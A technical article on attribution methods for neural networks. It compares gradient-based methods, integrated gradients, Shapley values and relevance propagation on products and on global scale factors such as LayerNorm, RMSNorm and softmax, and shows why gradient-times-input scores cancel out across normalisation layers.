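# Attribution Methods and Global Scale Factors in Neural Networks

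## Attribution, and the factors that rescale a whole layer

In machine learning, attribution is the task of dividing the credit for one output of a model among the things that produced it. For example, an engineer might want to know which pixels led a network to label a photograph "fireboat", or how much each earlier word in a sentence contributed to a language model's prediction of the next word. An attribution method returns a score for each input, representing how much of the output is due to it. Engineers use these scores to debug models, and auditors use them to look for inputs or internal parts that affect the output but shouldn't.

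Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined attribution in a form that much later work uses. The network is a function f of a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A second list x′, the baseline, represents the absence of the input, such as a black image or a vector of zeros in place of a word's vector. An attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x) relative to the baseline. The xᵢ can also be internal components of the network, such as the attention heads and single neurons that Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) score in language models in *Matryoshka attribution*.

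Attribution is simple for a linear function. If f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂ and the baseline is zero, the first input contributes 2x₁, the second contributes 5x₂, and the two add up to the output. Neural networks are not linear, and when inputs interact, there is no longer a single way to say how much of the output is due to each one.

### What "due to" can mean

A workshop has one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels, so it can build one bicycle. With x₁ frames and x₂ pairs of wheels, the output is f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), here at the point (1, 3). The function and the point come from Sundararajan and colleagues, but the bicycle interpretation does not. How much of the output is due to the frame, and how much to the wheels?

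One way to assign credit is to measure the effect of a tiny change. This gives the frame all the credit, because if stock came in fractions, a small increase in frames would slightly increase the number of bicycles, while a small change in wheels in either direction would make no difference.

The effect of removal is different, because removing either the frame or the wheels leaves no bicycle. Each part therefore scores 1, and the two scores add up to 2, although the workshop built only one bicycle.

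An accountant wants to divide one bicycle's revenue fairly among its parts, with shares that sum to 1. Two standard methods disagree even on this problem. Sundararajan and colleagues report that their own method, integrated gradients, credits the frame with all the revenue, while the Shapley value credits each of the two parts with half. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

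The baseline matters as much as the question. All these figures use an empty workshop as the baseline. If the frame was there from the start, the baseline is (1, 0), only the wheels have changed, and a sensible division has to credit them with the whole bicycle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, shows a similar shift with a product of two inputs and treats both answers as valid relative to their baselines. A black picture is at least a natural baseline for images, but nobody has an equally good candidate for the inside of a network. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety lab Apollo Research, considers zero and the average activation as baselines for a hidden layer, finds consistency problems with both, and leaves the choice open.

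Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects. A causal effect is the change in a prediction after an outside intervention on a feature. Most attribution methods instead calculate a quantity relative to a chosen reference, which is causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. The warning matters most for features of the world, such as a patient's age. It matters less inside a network, where a researcher can overwrite an activation, run the rest of the model and observe the result. Researchers can therefore measure faithfulness, the agreement between the scores and what the model does under a stated intervention. The intervention must be stated because scores that are faithful to removal can be unfaithful to a tiny change, as the workshop shows.

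### Five families of methods

The cheapest family starts from the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the input's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

On a linear function with a zero baseline, this returns exactly the terms of the sum. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all inputs, so the method is practical for models with many thousands of components. For an internal component, Arora and colleagues replace xᵢ with the component's value on the input of interest minus its value on a comparison input. They also caution that gradients can be an unreliable approximation of the effect of actually replacing the component.

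Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example in which the gradient misses an input's entire effect. Their function is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though it is the only input and the output has risen from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients avoid this by accumulating the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

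aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the flat example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. The formula is older than its use on neural networks. Economists know it as the Aumann-Shapley method, which divides the cost of a joint project among the people whose demands created it.

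The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Suppose the inputs arrive one at a time in random order, each switching from its baseline value to its actual value on arrival. The score of input i is the change in the output at the moment i arrives, averaged over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when exactly the inputs in the set S have arrived, then

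aᵢ = Σ_S ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the probability that the members of S, and nobody else, come before i. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so researchers sample orders instead.

Leave-one-out keeps only the case in which i arrives last:

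aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to xᵢ′)

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on interpretability, describes the procedure for a language model. The model runs on the full text to get the probability p of the output, then runs again with word i masked to get pᵢ. The word's score is p − pᵢ. Researchers also call this method ablation. It requires one extra run per input, which is a burden when the inputs are all the neurons of a large model. It also leaves out joint effects. Arora and colleagues point out that components need not combine linearly, so a complete causal account would require a run for every subset of them, which again means 2ⁿ runs.

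Relevance propagation works from the output backwards. It starts with the output score as the "relevance" R of the last unit and passes this amount back through the network, layer by layer, under rules that keep the total the same:

Σᵢ Rᵢ (in one layer) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (in the layer above)

The simplest rule applies to a unit j that adds up terms zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, each an input times a weight. Every input receives a part of the unit's relevance in proportion to its term:

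Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

The best-known version is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The proportional rule is natural for sums, but someone has to choose a different rule for layers that multiply or divide.

No answer key exists for any of this. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, note that the field has no consensus on what a correct explanation is. Researchers therefore often compare methods by the general properties they satisfy, the axioms. Five of them recur:

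- Completeness: the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). (Game theorists say efficiency; in relevance propagation the word is conservation.)
- Dummy: an input on which f does not depend scores zero.
- Additivity, or linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two inputs that can swap places without changing f score the same, if their values and baselines are equal.
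- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores.

In the examples above, leave-one-out broke completeness in the workshop, and gradient times input broke it on the flat function. Sundararajan and colleagues show that relevance propagation can break implementation invariance, because its rules follow the layers of the network, and two networks built differently can compute the same function. Researchers disagree about how much such failures should count against a method.

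### Where a transformer rescales a whole vector

Current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector, and it updates that vector by addition. In every layer an attention block brings in information from other tokens, a block called the MLP then processes each token separately, and both blocks add their result to the vector. The running sum is the residual stream. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, write one layer of their language model as

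h = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x))

h_out = h + MLP(RMSNorm(h))

and they apply RMSNorm once more before the step that turns the last vector into scores for the next token. The additions pose no problem for attribution. The normalisations do.

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the original form. For a vector a with n entries,

LayerNorm(a)ᵢ = γᵢ · (aᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

where μ is the mean of the n entries, σ is their standard deviation, and γᵢ and βᵢ are constants that the model learned in training. All entries share the same μ and σ, and every entry has a hand in both. The number 1/σ is a global scale factor: it multiplies a whole vector of activations, and its own value depends on all of them. (The mean μ ties the entries together too, but by subtraction, which is easier to handle.)

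Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and kept the division:

RMSNorm(a)ᵢ = γᵢ · aᵢ / RMS(a), with RMS(a) = √((a₁² + … + aₙ²) / n)

Here the factor is 1/RMS(a), which again depends on every entry. Zhang and Sennrich found that RMSNorm gave results comparable to LayerNorm's with 7% to 64% less running time, depending on the model. They also proved that RMSNorm is scale-invariant, a property that causes much of the trouble for attribution. If every entry doubles, RMS(a) doubles too, so the output doesn't change. LayerNorm is also scale-invariant. Real code departs from this very slightly because programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, as Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) mention in a footnote to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*.

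The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), normalises after each addition. Later designers moved this step to the input of each block, as in OPEN-1B. Kan and colleagues list Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the models that normalise both the input and the output of a block, so each block's output is divided once before it joins the residual stream. Some models also normalise inside attention. Türkoğlu (2026) compared the published code of open models in *The novelty exposed* and found that Qwen3 differs from Llama by this step.

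Türkoğlu's counts also suggest that a few formulas can cover many architectures. The widely used Hugging Face code library gained 48 language-model architectures in 2025. In 39 of them, at least two of the three main building blocks (attention, MLP and the layer that joins them) reuse code from an earlier model, most often Llama. Some of this reuse comes from a coding convention of the library, so the count overstates how similar the designs are.

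Attention has a divisor of its own. In the formula of Vaswani and colleagues, each token t has a query vector qₜ, a key vector kₜ and a value vector vₜ, all of them learned projections of the token's current vector. The output of attention at token t is

outputₜ = Σⱼ exp(zₜⱼ) vⱼ / Σₘ exp(zₜₘ), with zₜⱼ = qₜ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query, a fixed number. The factor is 1/Σₘ exp(zₜₘ), the softmax denominator. It depends on the query at t and on the keys of all the tokens that t may attend to, and on none of the values. Because of this division the weights on the values sum to one, so a token whose value vector is zero can still alter the output by drawing weight away from others.

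Gated MLPs are a near relative. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several, and the one that PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later adopted, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), is SwiGLU:

MLP(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

W, V and W₂ are weight matrices, ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)). The vector xV holds the values and Swish(xW) holds the gates, which can shrink a value almost to zero or let it through. Shazeer measured a lower prediction error than with ungated MLPs of equal size but offered no explanation. Each gate multiplies one hidden unit rather than the whole vector, so it is not strictly a global scale factor, but both the gate and the value it multiplies depend on every entry of x. Gates are also spreading beyond the MLP, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) mentions gated attention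 in large language models.

All four operations share a form, y = s(x) · g(x), in which g is the content and s is the factor that rescales it. (LayerNorm adds the constant βᵢ afterwards.)

| Operation | Content g | Factor s | What s depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | γᵢ(aᵢ − μ) | 1/σ | every entry of the token's vector |
| RMSNorm | γᵢaᵢ | 1/RMS(a) | every entry of the token's vector |
| Softmax attention | Σⱼ exp(zₜⱼ) vⱼ | 1/Σₘ exp(zₜₘ) | the query at t and all visible keys |
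| Gated MLP, one hidden unit | (xV)ᵢ | Swish((xW)ᵢ) | every entry of x |

### A factor with no inputs of its own

In the product s(x) · g(x), each factor s in the table is computed from the same x as g. Any credit given to s must therefore be passed on to the inputs xᵢ, and a single xᵢ may affect y both through the content g and through the factor s. Sharing the credit between s and g would be reasonable if s were an independent input, like the volume knob on an amplifier, which can be set independently of the signal. An analyst can let s change whenever an input changes (a live scale), which leaves both routes open, or hold s at its value on the original input (a frozen scale), which closes the route through s.

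Whether a gate can be adjusted independently depends on which components the analyst wants to score. It can if the components are the gate and the value of a hidden unit, because a researcher can overwrite either one and keep the other, but not if the components are the entries of x.

The smallest example that shows the difficulty has two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ / √(e + x₁² + x₂²)

The stabiliser e is a tiny positive number added only to keep f defined at (0, 0), where f equals 0. At (3, 4), the square root is about 5 and the output is about 3/5 = 0.6. Apart from a constant factor of √2 and the learned γ, f is the first entry of RMSNorm's output for a vector with two entries. The content is x₁ and the factor is one over the square root.

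The second input changes the output even though it does not appear in the numerator. If x₂ goes from 4 to 6, the output falls from 0.6 to about 0.45. In a language model, x₂ could be a component that adds nothing directly to a particular word's score but lowers it by making the whole vector longer.

One could argue that the 4 deserves zero credit because all of the content comes from the 3, although the dummy axiom does not justify that score, since f depends on x₂. One could also argue for a negative score, because a larger x₂ makes the output smaller. The size of that score might depend on whether the analyst changes x₂ slightly, removes it or calculates its share of the 0.6. Under completeness with a zero baseline, the two scores must add up to 0.6, so if x₂ scores below zero, x₁ must receive more than the entire output.

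## How each method splits a plain product

In the example x₁ / √(e + x₁² + x₂²), x₁ appears in both factors of a product. The methods disagree even when the factors share no variables and can be set independently, so it helps to start with that case.

Let y = abc with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, so that y = 24, and let the baseline be zero.

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. For a, the derivative is bc = 12, so the score is 12 × 2 = 24. The same calculation gives 8 × 3 = 24 for b and 6 × 4 = 24 for c. The three scores add up to 72, three times the output.

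Leave-one-out also gives 24 to each factor, because setting any factor to zero makes the output zero. The two methods agree because y is linear in a when b and c are fixed, so the slope times the change in a is exactly the change in y. They therefore agree on every multilinear function, meaning a sum of products in which each variable appears at most once in each product.

For integrated gradients, the point a fraction α of the way along the line is (2α, 3α, 4α). The derivative with respect to a at that point is 12α², which integrates to 4 from α = 0 to 1, so a scores 2 × 4 = 8. The other two factors also score 8. The Shapley value gives the same result, because the output stays at zero until the last factor is set to its value, then jumps to 24, and each factor is last in a third of the orders.

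| Method | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

A score of 24 for a correctly measures the effect of removing a, which lowers the output by 24. But such scores become misleading when we add them up or compare them across a network. Suppose the output is abc + d, with d = 24. Each term supplies half of the output, but gradient times input gives the group {a, b, c} a total of 72 and d a score of 24. In general, it counts a product of n factors n times, so a group of components looks more important just because the network multiplies them together.

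This happens in real architectures. Mamba is a sequence model in which each block multiplies the output of a recurrent unit by a gate, and both depend on the block's input x. *MambaLRP* (2024) includes a short derivation for this gate. If gradient times input returns the right total for the unit and for the gate taken separately, it returns twice the right total for their product. In a plain chain of such blocks, with no connections that skip a block, the doubling would compound, and ten blocks would inflate the total 1,024 times. (Some relevance-propagation rules split the relevance equally at each gate for this reason.)

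### The corner of the rectangle

A zero baseline hides part of the problem, because the product stays at zero until every factor has changed. If a rectangle instead grows from 2 by 3 to 5 by 7, its area rises by 29, from 6 to 35. The extra width alone would add 3 × 3 = 9, and the extra height alone would add 2 × 4 = 8. The remaining 12 is a 3 by 4 corner that exists only because both sides grew.

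For any two factors u and v that start at u₀ and v₀ and change by Δu and Δv, the change in the product is

Δ(uv) = v₀Δu + u₀Δv + ΔuΔv

The first two terms have obvious owners and the third does not. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, ran into this term when they introduced DeepLIFT, a method that compares every neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the difference back through the network. They gave half of the joint term to each factor:

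score of u = Δu · (v₀ + Δv/2)

score of v = Δv · (u₀ + Δu/2)

Each bracket is the average of the other factor's old and new values. The width's attribution is 3 × 5 = 15 and the height's is 4 × 3.5 = 14, for a total of 29. Derivatives at the end point would give 21 and 20, which counts the corner twice, while derivatives at the starting point would give 9 and 8, which leaves it out. Shrikumar and colleagues fairly call their multipliers "viable choices", since the algebra doesn't require an equal split.

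In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) looked for a reason to prefer one split. Their main example is a firm that spends apc on a foreign good, where a is the amount, p the price in foreign currency and c the exchange rate. The firm might want to use the scores to set bonuses, because manufacturing influences the amount, procurement negotiates the price, and nobody at the firm controls the exchange rate. Over a quarter, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90.

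| Variable | Derivative at the start × change | Derivative at the end × change | Equal split of joint terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1 | 18 | 8.6 |
| Price | 44 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| Exchange rate | 2 | 30 | 15.1 |
| Total | 47 | 130.5 | 86 |

The total is 130.5 because derivatives at the end point count joint effects more than once. Changing each variable alone produces changes that sum to 47. The joint effects of pairs add 33.5, and the joint effect of all three adds 5.5, for an actual change of 86. The end-point derivatives count each pair effect twice and the triple effect three times, which gives 47 + 67 + 16.5 = 130.5. Taking the derivatives at the halfway point gives the correct total for two factors, but for these three it gives 84.6 instead of 86.

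The last column divides every joint effect equally among the variables that take part in it. It follows from a formula that Sun and Sundararajan give for three factors. If the variables go from r₁, r₂, r₃ to s₁, s₂, s₃, the first one scores

(s₁ − r₁) · (2r₂r₃ + 2s₂s₃ + r₂s₃ + s₂r₃) / 6

### Five axioms and one method

Equal splitting sounds fair, but so might other rules, such as dividing a joint effect in proportion to the solo effects. Sun and Sundararajan proved that, for a certain class of functions, only one method satisfies five axioms. Completeness is already part of their definition of an attribution. Two of the five are Dummy and Additivity, in the sense introduced earlier. The others are:

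- Conditional Nonnegativity: if the function never falls as a variable rises within the range in question, and the variable did rise, its score is not negative.
- Affine Scale Invariance: the scores don't depend on the units or the zero point of a variable, so a temperature in Celsius gets the same score as one in Fahrenheit.
- Anonymity: if the variables swap names, their scores swap with them.

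The class contains every sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one, which is a sum of functions of one variable each, such as x₁² + sin x₂. For the separable part, Dummy and Additivity leave only one possible answer. For the multilinear part, Dummy (in a slightly stronger, local form), Additivity and Conditional Nonnegativity together require a method to switch the variables from their start values to their end values one at a time and take a weighted average over the orders. Affine Scale Invariance then makes the weights the same for all start and end values. Finally, Anonymity makes the weights equal across orders, which gives the Shapley value.

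Integrated gradients also satisfy all five axioms, on every function for which the integral exists. Since only one method can do so on this class, the two must coincide there, and that is why both gave 8, 8 and 8 above. Sun and Sundararajan also proved the converse: if the two methods agree for all start and end values, the function belongs to the class. Outside it, at least two methods meet the five axioms and give different scores, so these axioms can't pick a winner. (Other uniqueness theorems use other axioms.)

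The theorem also saves computation. For a product of n factors, Sun and Sundararajan give an algorithm whose running time grows with n² rather than 2ⁿ.

One choice remains within the class, and it matters a great deal for scale factors. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for 100 clicks on search ads at $1 each and 100 clicks on content ads at $0.01 each. Later, both prices double and the content ads get 10,000 clicks. Spending rises from $101 to $400, but the average price per click falls from about 50 cents to 4 cents because almost all the clicks are now on the cheaper content ads.

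Suppose the advertiser takes total clicks and average price as the two variables. Their product is the spending, so the theorem applies, and the average price gets a score of about −$2,397. If the two prices and two click counts are separate variables, the theorem still applies, but the prices together get +$150.50. Sun and Sundararajan consider the second answer more meaningful, which seems right because no price went down. The average price depends on every click count, even though it looks like an independent factor. Similarly, the factor 1/RMS(a) in a normalisation layer depends on every entry of a.

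### Which shared factors cause disagreement

It would be natural to conclude that the two methods part ways as soon as a factor depends on all the inputs. That isn't so. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂) · x₁

with x₁ as the content and x₁ + x₂ as the scale factor. Multiplied out, f is x₁² + x₁x₂. The first term is additively separable and the second is multilinear, so f is in the class. At (3, 4) with a zero baseline the output is 21. The term x₁² gives 9 to the first input, and the two inputs share the 12 from x₁x₂. The scores are 15 and 6 under both methods. An analyst who first gives half of the 21 to each factor, and then divides the scale factor's 10.5 in the ratio 3 to 4, also arrives at 15 and 6.

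The proof of the converse supplies a quick test. A smooth function belongs to the class exactly when

∂³f / ∂xᵢ²∂xⱼ = 0 for every pair of different variables i and j

For (x₁ + x₂)x₁ this derivative is zero. Every product of two weighted sums of the inputs passes, because it contains only squares and products of two inputs. A hidden unit in a gated MLP would also pass if its gate had no Swish function. A product of three weighted sums usually contains terms such as x₁²x₂, for which this derivative is 2.

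For x₁²x₂ with a zero baseline, the Shapley value still gives each input half the output, because the output is zero when either input is zero. For integrated gradients, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂, which becomes 2α²x₁x₂ along the line from the baseline and integrates to ⅔x₁x₂. Multiplying by x₁ gives the first input two thirds of the output, which leaves one third for the second. At (2, 3), where the output is 12, the Shapley scores are 6 and 6, and the integrated gradients are 8 and 4.

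Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that integrated gradients divide a product of powers among its inputs in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. In their example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, integrated gradients assign 100/101 of the output to x₁. They call the Shapley value's equal split "unsophisticated" and, given that the formula is known, intuitively incorrect.

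A cylinder gives some reason to doubt that. Its volume is πr²h, so integrated gradients credit the radius with two thirds and the height with one third. If the engineer had recorded the area of the base, A = πr², instead of the radius, the volume of the same cylinder would be Ah, and integrated gradients would credit the base with half. The Shapley value gives one half either way. Sun and Sundararajan note that it is unaffected by any change of scale that preserves the order of a variable's values, whereas integrated gradients are unaffected only by changes such as Celsius to Fahrenheit.

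This objection matters less when the variable has a natural scale. A cylinder's base can be described equally well by its radius or its area. But transformer components add their outputs to the residual stream, and squaring the outputs first would break that addition, so the objection is somewhat weaker inside a network. Integrated gradients are still not necessarily the better choice there. If an auditor plans to switch components fully on or off, the exponents don't affect the result, and the Shapley value describes that experiment.

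### Products with thousands of factors

The exact Shapley formula is impractical to compute for long products unless the product structure allows a shortcut. Game theorists call the game for a product a product game. *Cooperative product games* (Dehez, 2023) defines it by giving each player a number. To find a group's value, multiply its members' numbers, then subtract 1 so that an empty group has value 0.

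An absent factor therefore counts as 1 instead of 0. With factors 2, 3 and 4, the output rises from 1 to 24, and the Shapley values divide this increase of 23 into 5.5, 8 and 9.5. Under the zero baseline, each factor scored 8. The joint effect of a group of factors is found by subtracting 1 from each and multiplying the results, and the factors in the group share it equally. A factor of exactly 1 then scores zero, as it should, because it doesn't change the output.

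Without the subtraction, which has no influence on the scores, the Shapley value of the factor uᵢ is a single integral:

φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) · ∫₀¹ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − t + t·uⱼ) dt

The derivation lets every other factor join independently with the same probability t. Factor j is then uⱼ with probability t and 1 otherwise, so its average is 1 − t + t·uⱼ. Because the factors join independently, the average of their product is the product of their averages. Averaging this over all t between 0 and 1 reproduces the Shapley weights. For the factor 2 in the example, the integral of (1 + 2t)(1 + 3t) from 0 to 1 is 1 + 2.5 + 2 = 5.5.

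The same integral is the integrated gradient from a baseline of ones. The expression 1 − t + t·uⱼ is the point a fraction t of the way from 1 to uⱼ, and the product of the other factors is the derivative with respect to uᵢ. So the agreement that Sun and Sundararajan proved can be seen in the formula.

*Computing Exact Shapley Values in Polynomial Time for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) uses the product structure of models that compare a new input with each training example. For each example, the model multiplies the similarities of the individual features, then adds up these products with learned weights. The paper's algorithm, PKeX-Shapley, groups the subsets of features by size and computes the sum for each size recursively, which takes polynomial rather than exponential time.

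This method drops absent features from the product, so its baseline, the output with no features present, is the sum of the learned weights. For the usual bell-shaped similarity measure, a factor of 1 means a perfect match, so the baseline corresponds to an input that matches every training example at once. The scores are exact, but they are measured relative to an input that normally doesn't exist.

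*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the integral numerically. For d factors, the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so the Gauss-Legendre rule, a standard method of numerical integration, gives the exact result with d/2 evaluation points, rounded up. Three factors, for example, need two points. For other baselines, QuadraSHAP replaces the 1 for an absent factor with that factor's value at the baseline. If the user accepts a small error, the program calculates in advance how many points are enough.

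The biggest test of QuadraSHAP used a brain-tumour survival model with 396,065 features. The exact rule used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With an allowed error of one millionth, 41 to 53 points were enough, and the time fell to 0.36 seconds. On a synthetic problem with 1,000 features, PKeX-Shapley took 79.4 seconds per input, while QuadraSHAP took 0.055 seconds with the same allowed error and on the same processor.

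Wei and Wei, in a later revision of *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025), raise three objections to QuadraSHAP. First, most of the evaluation points are irrational, so "exact" means exact up to rounding. Second, the operation counts leave out the work of finding the points. Third, the error bound contains a quantity that nobody had calculated. The September 2026 version of QuadraSHAP includes a bound that the program can compute from the factors, which answers the third objection. The second objection matters when there are 198,033 points but hardly at all when there are 50. Wei and Wei's own scheme computes one player's value and derives the others from it, which is possible because the values in a product game are closely related.

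All these algorithms need a model that is a product, or a sum of products, in which each factor depends on a single feature. Several statistical models, such as Poisson regression and naive Bayes, have this form, but a normalisation layer does not.

### Taking logarithms first

The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums are easy to attribute. *X-SHAP* (Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle, 2020) proposes calculating Shapley values for ln f instead of f and then exponentiating them, which gives scores that multiply to the prediction. In one example about house prices near Boston, the value of one feature multiplies the predicted price by 0.91 and the age of the buildings multiplies it by 1.02. Insurance analysts already interpret their models using multiplicative factors like these.

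For the factors 2, 3 and 4 with a baseline of ones, the scores are ln 2, ln 3 and ln 4, or ×2, ×3 and ×4 after undoing the logarithm. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients give the same scores because there is no joint effect left to divide among the factors. Taking the logarithm doesn't help gradient times input. The derivative of ln y with respect to a factor a is 1/a, so every factor scores 1 whatever its size.

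The drawback is that the scores now divide the change in the logarithm of spending, not the change in spending itself. The firm's spending rose by 86, to 22.5 times its original level. The price of the good accounts for 80% of the change in the logarithm but, by the equal split, for 72% of the change in money. If an accountant applied the logarithmic percentages to the 86, they would attribute 68.6 to procurement instead of 62.3. The method also loses additivity, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. If the firm buys two goods, its total spending is a sum of two products, and neural networks contain many such sums.

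A logarithm also rules out the zero baseline, because ln 0 is minus infinity. Bouneder and colleagues require strictly positive outputs, which suits house prices and insurance claims. Activations can be negative, and removing a component often means setting it to zero. (QuadraSHAP uses logarithms too and keeps track of the signs separately, but only to stop long products from overflowing. It converts back before it reports anything.)

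For some outputs, the logarithm is the natural scale anyway. Mohammadi and colleagues point out in their discussion of QuadraSHAP that features in logistic regression multiply the odds and add to the log-odds, and that exact Shapley values for the probability itself are intractable in general. The difference between two of a language model's output scores is also a log-odds, so an analyst who explains that difference has already taken a logarithm at the output, but this doesn't turn the multiplications deeper in the network into sums.

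Nor does it settle the example with the norm. Without the stabiliser e,

ln f = ln x₁ − ½ ln(x₁² + x₂²)

The logarithm separates the content from the scale factor. When the inputs go from (1, 1) to (3, 4), the first term rises by ln 3, about 1.10, all due to x₁. The second term falls by about 1.26 because both inputs change. The Shapley value splits this fall into −0.50 for x₁ and −0.76 for x₂, whereas integrated gradients split it into −0.45 and −0.81.

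## Gradients through a normalisation layer

Gradient times input counts a product of three factors three times. At a normalisation layer it errs in the other direction and counts the output zero times. To see this in the example f = x₁ / √(e + x₁² + x₂²), ignore the tiny e for a moment and write r for √(x₁² + x₂²), which is 5 at the point (3, 4). The derivatives are

∂f/∂x₁ = x₂² / r³ = 16/125 = 0.128

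∂f/∂x₂ = −x₁x₂ / r³ = −12/125 = −0.096

The scores are 3 × 0.128 = +0.384 and 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384. They add up to 0, although the output is 0.6.

An input can affect f through the content and through the scale factor 1/r. x₁ scores 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 through the content, as it would if the divisor were a constant. x₁ scores −0.216 and x₂ scores −0.384 through the scale factor, which sum to −0.6 and exactly cancel the score from the content.

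### Euler's theorem

The cancellation has nothing to do with the numbers 3 and 4. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number c multiplies the output by cᵏ. For such functions, Euler's theorem says that

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = k · f(x)

Differentiating both sides of f(cx) = cᵏf(x) with respect to c and then setting c = 1 shows that the gradient-times-input scores sum to k times the output, where k is the degree of the function. A weighted sum of the inputs has degree 1, so its scores are complete. The product abc has degree 3, which is why its scores came to 72 instead of 24. A scale-invariant function has degree 0, so its scores sum to zero whatever the output is.

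The stabiliser e spoils the invariance slightly. With e included, the scores in the example sum to

f · e / (e + r²)

For e = 0.0001 this is 0.0000024, compared with an output of 0.6.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the general result for LayerNorm. Let x be the vector that enters the layer and y the vector that leaves it, before the learned constants γ and β. Let R stand for an entry's gradient-times-input score with respect to the network's final output. Their Proposition 3.2 is

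Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = ( e / (e + Var(x)) ) · Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

where Var(x) is the variance of the entries of x. The proof treats the layer as two steps. Subtracting the mean is homogeneous of degree 1, so it preserves the total. The division then reduces the total to the fraction e / (e + Var(x)). With a variance of 1 and a stabiliser of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 survives. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse". The total would survive only if e were much larger than the variance, but then the divisor would be almost constant and the layer would hardly normalise anything.

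The proposition is about the sum of the scores. Single scores can still be large, like the +0.384 and −0.384 above, so a picture of them may look reasonable. Errors arise when someone adds the scores up or reads one of them as a percentage of the output.

### A gradient at right angles to the activation

The scores sum to the dot product of the gradient and the activation vector, so a sum of zero means that the two are perpendicular. In the example, the gradient (0.128, −0.096) is 0.032 times (4, −3), which is perpendicular to (3, 4). Lengthening the activation vector to (6, 8) leaves the output at 0.6, because the output changes only when the vector's direction changes.

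For LayerNorm, the gradient is perpendicular to the centred activations, which are the activations minus their mean. Adding the same number to every activation doesn't change the output, so the gradient-times-input scores of the uncentred activations also sum to zero.

The same geometry applies to the components of a transformer. Suppose the vector v is the sum of component outputs c₁, c₂, and so on, and the output is f = w · v / |v| for some fixed weights w. The gradient-times-input score of component k is then

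(w · cₖ) / |v| − f · (cₖ · v) / |v|²

The first term is the component's direct contribution at the current length of v. The second term subtracts f times the component's share of the squared length. These shares add up to 1, so the deductions add up to the whole output.

As a result, a component that makes up most of the vector loses most of its credit. At (3, 1), the output is 0.949, but the first input's score is only 0.095. At (3, 0), the first input alone produces an output of 1, yet both scores are 0.

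### From one layer to a whole network

So far the result covers only the input of a normalisation layer. In a transformer, most vectors also bypass the normalisation. For example, the first half of a layer in OPEN-1B is h = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x)), where x reaches h both through the attention block and by addition. Scores that come back through the block cancel, but those that come back through the addition may not.

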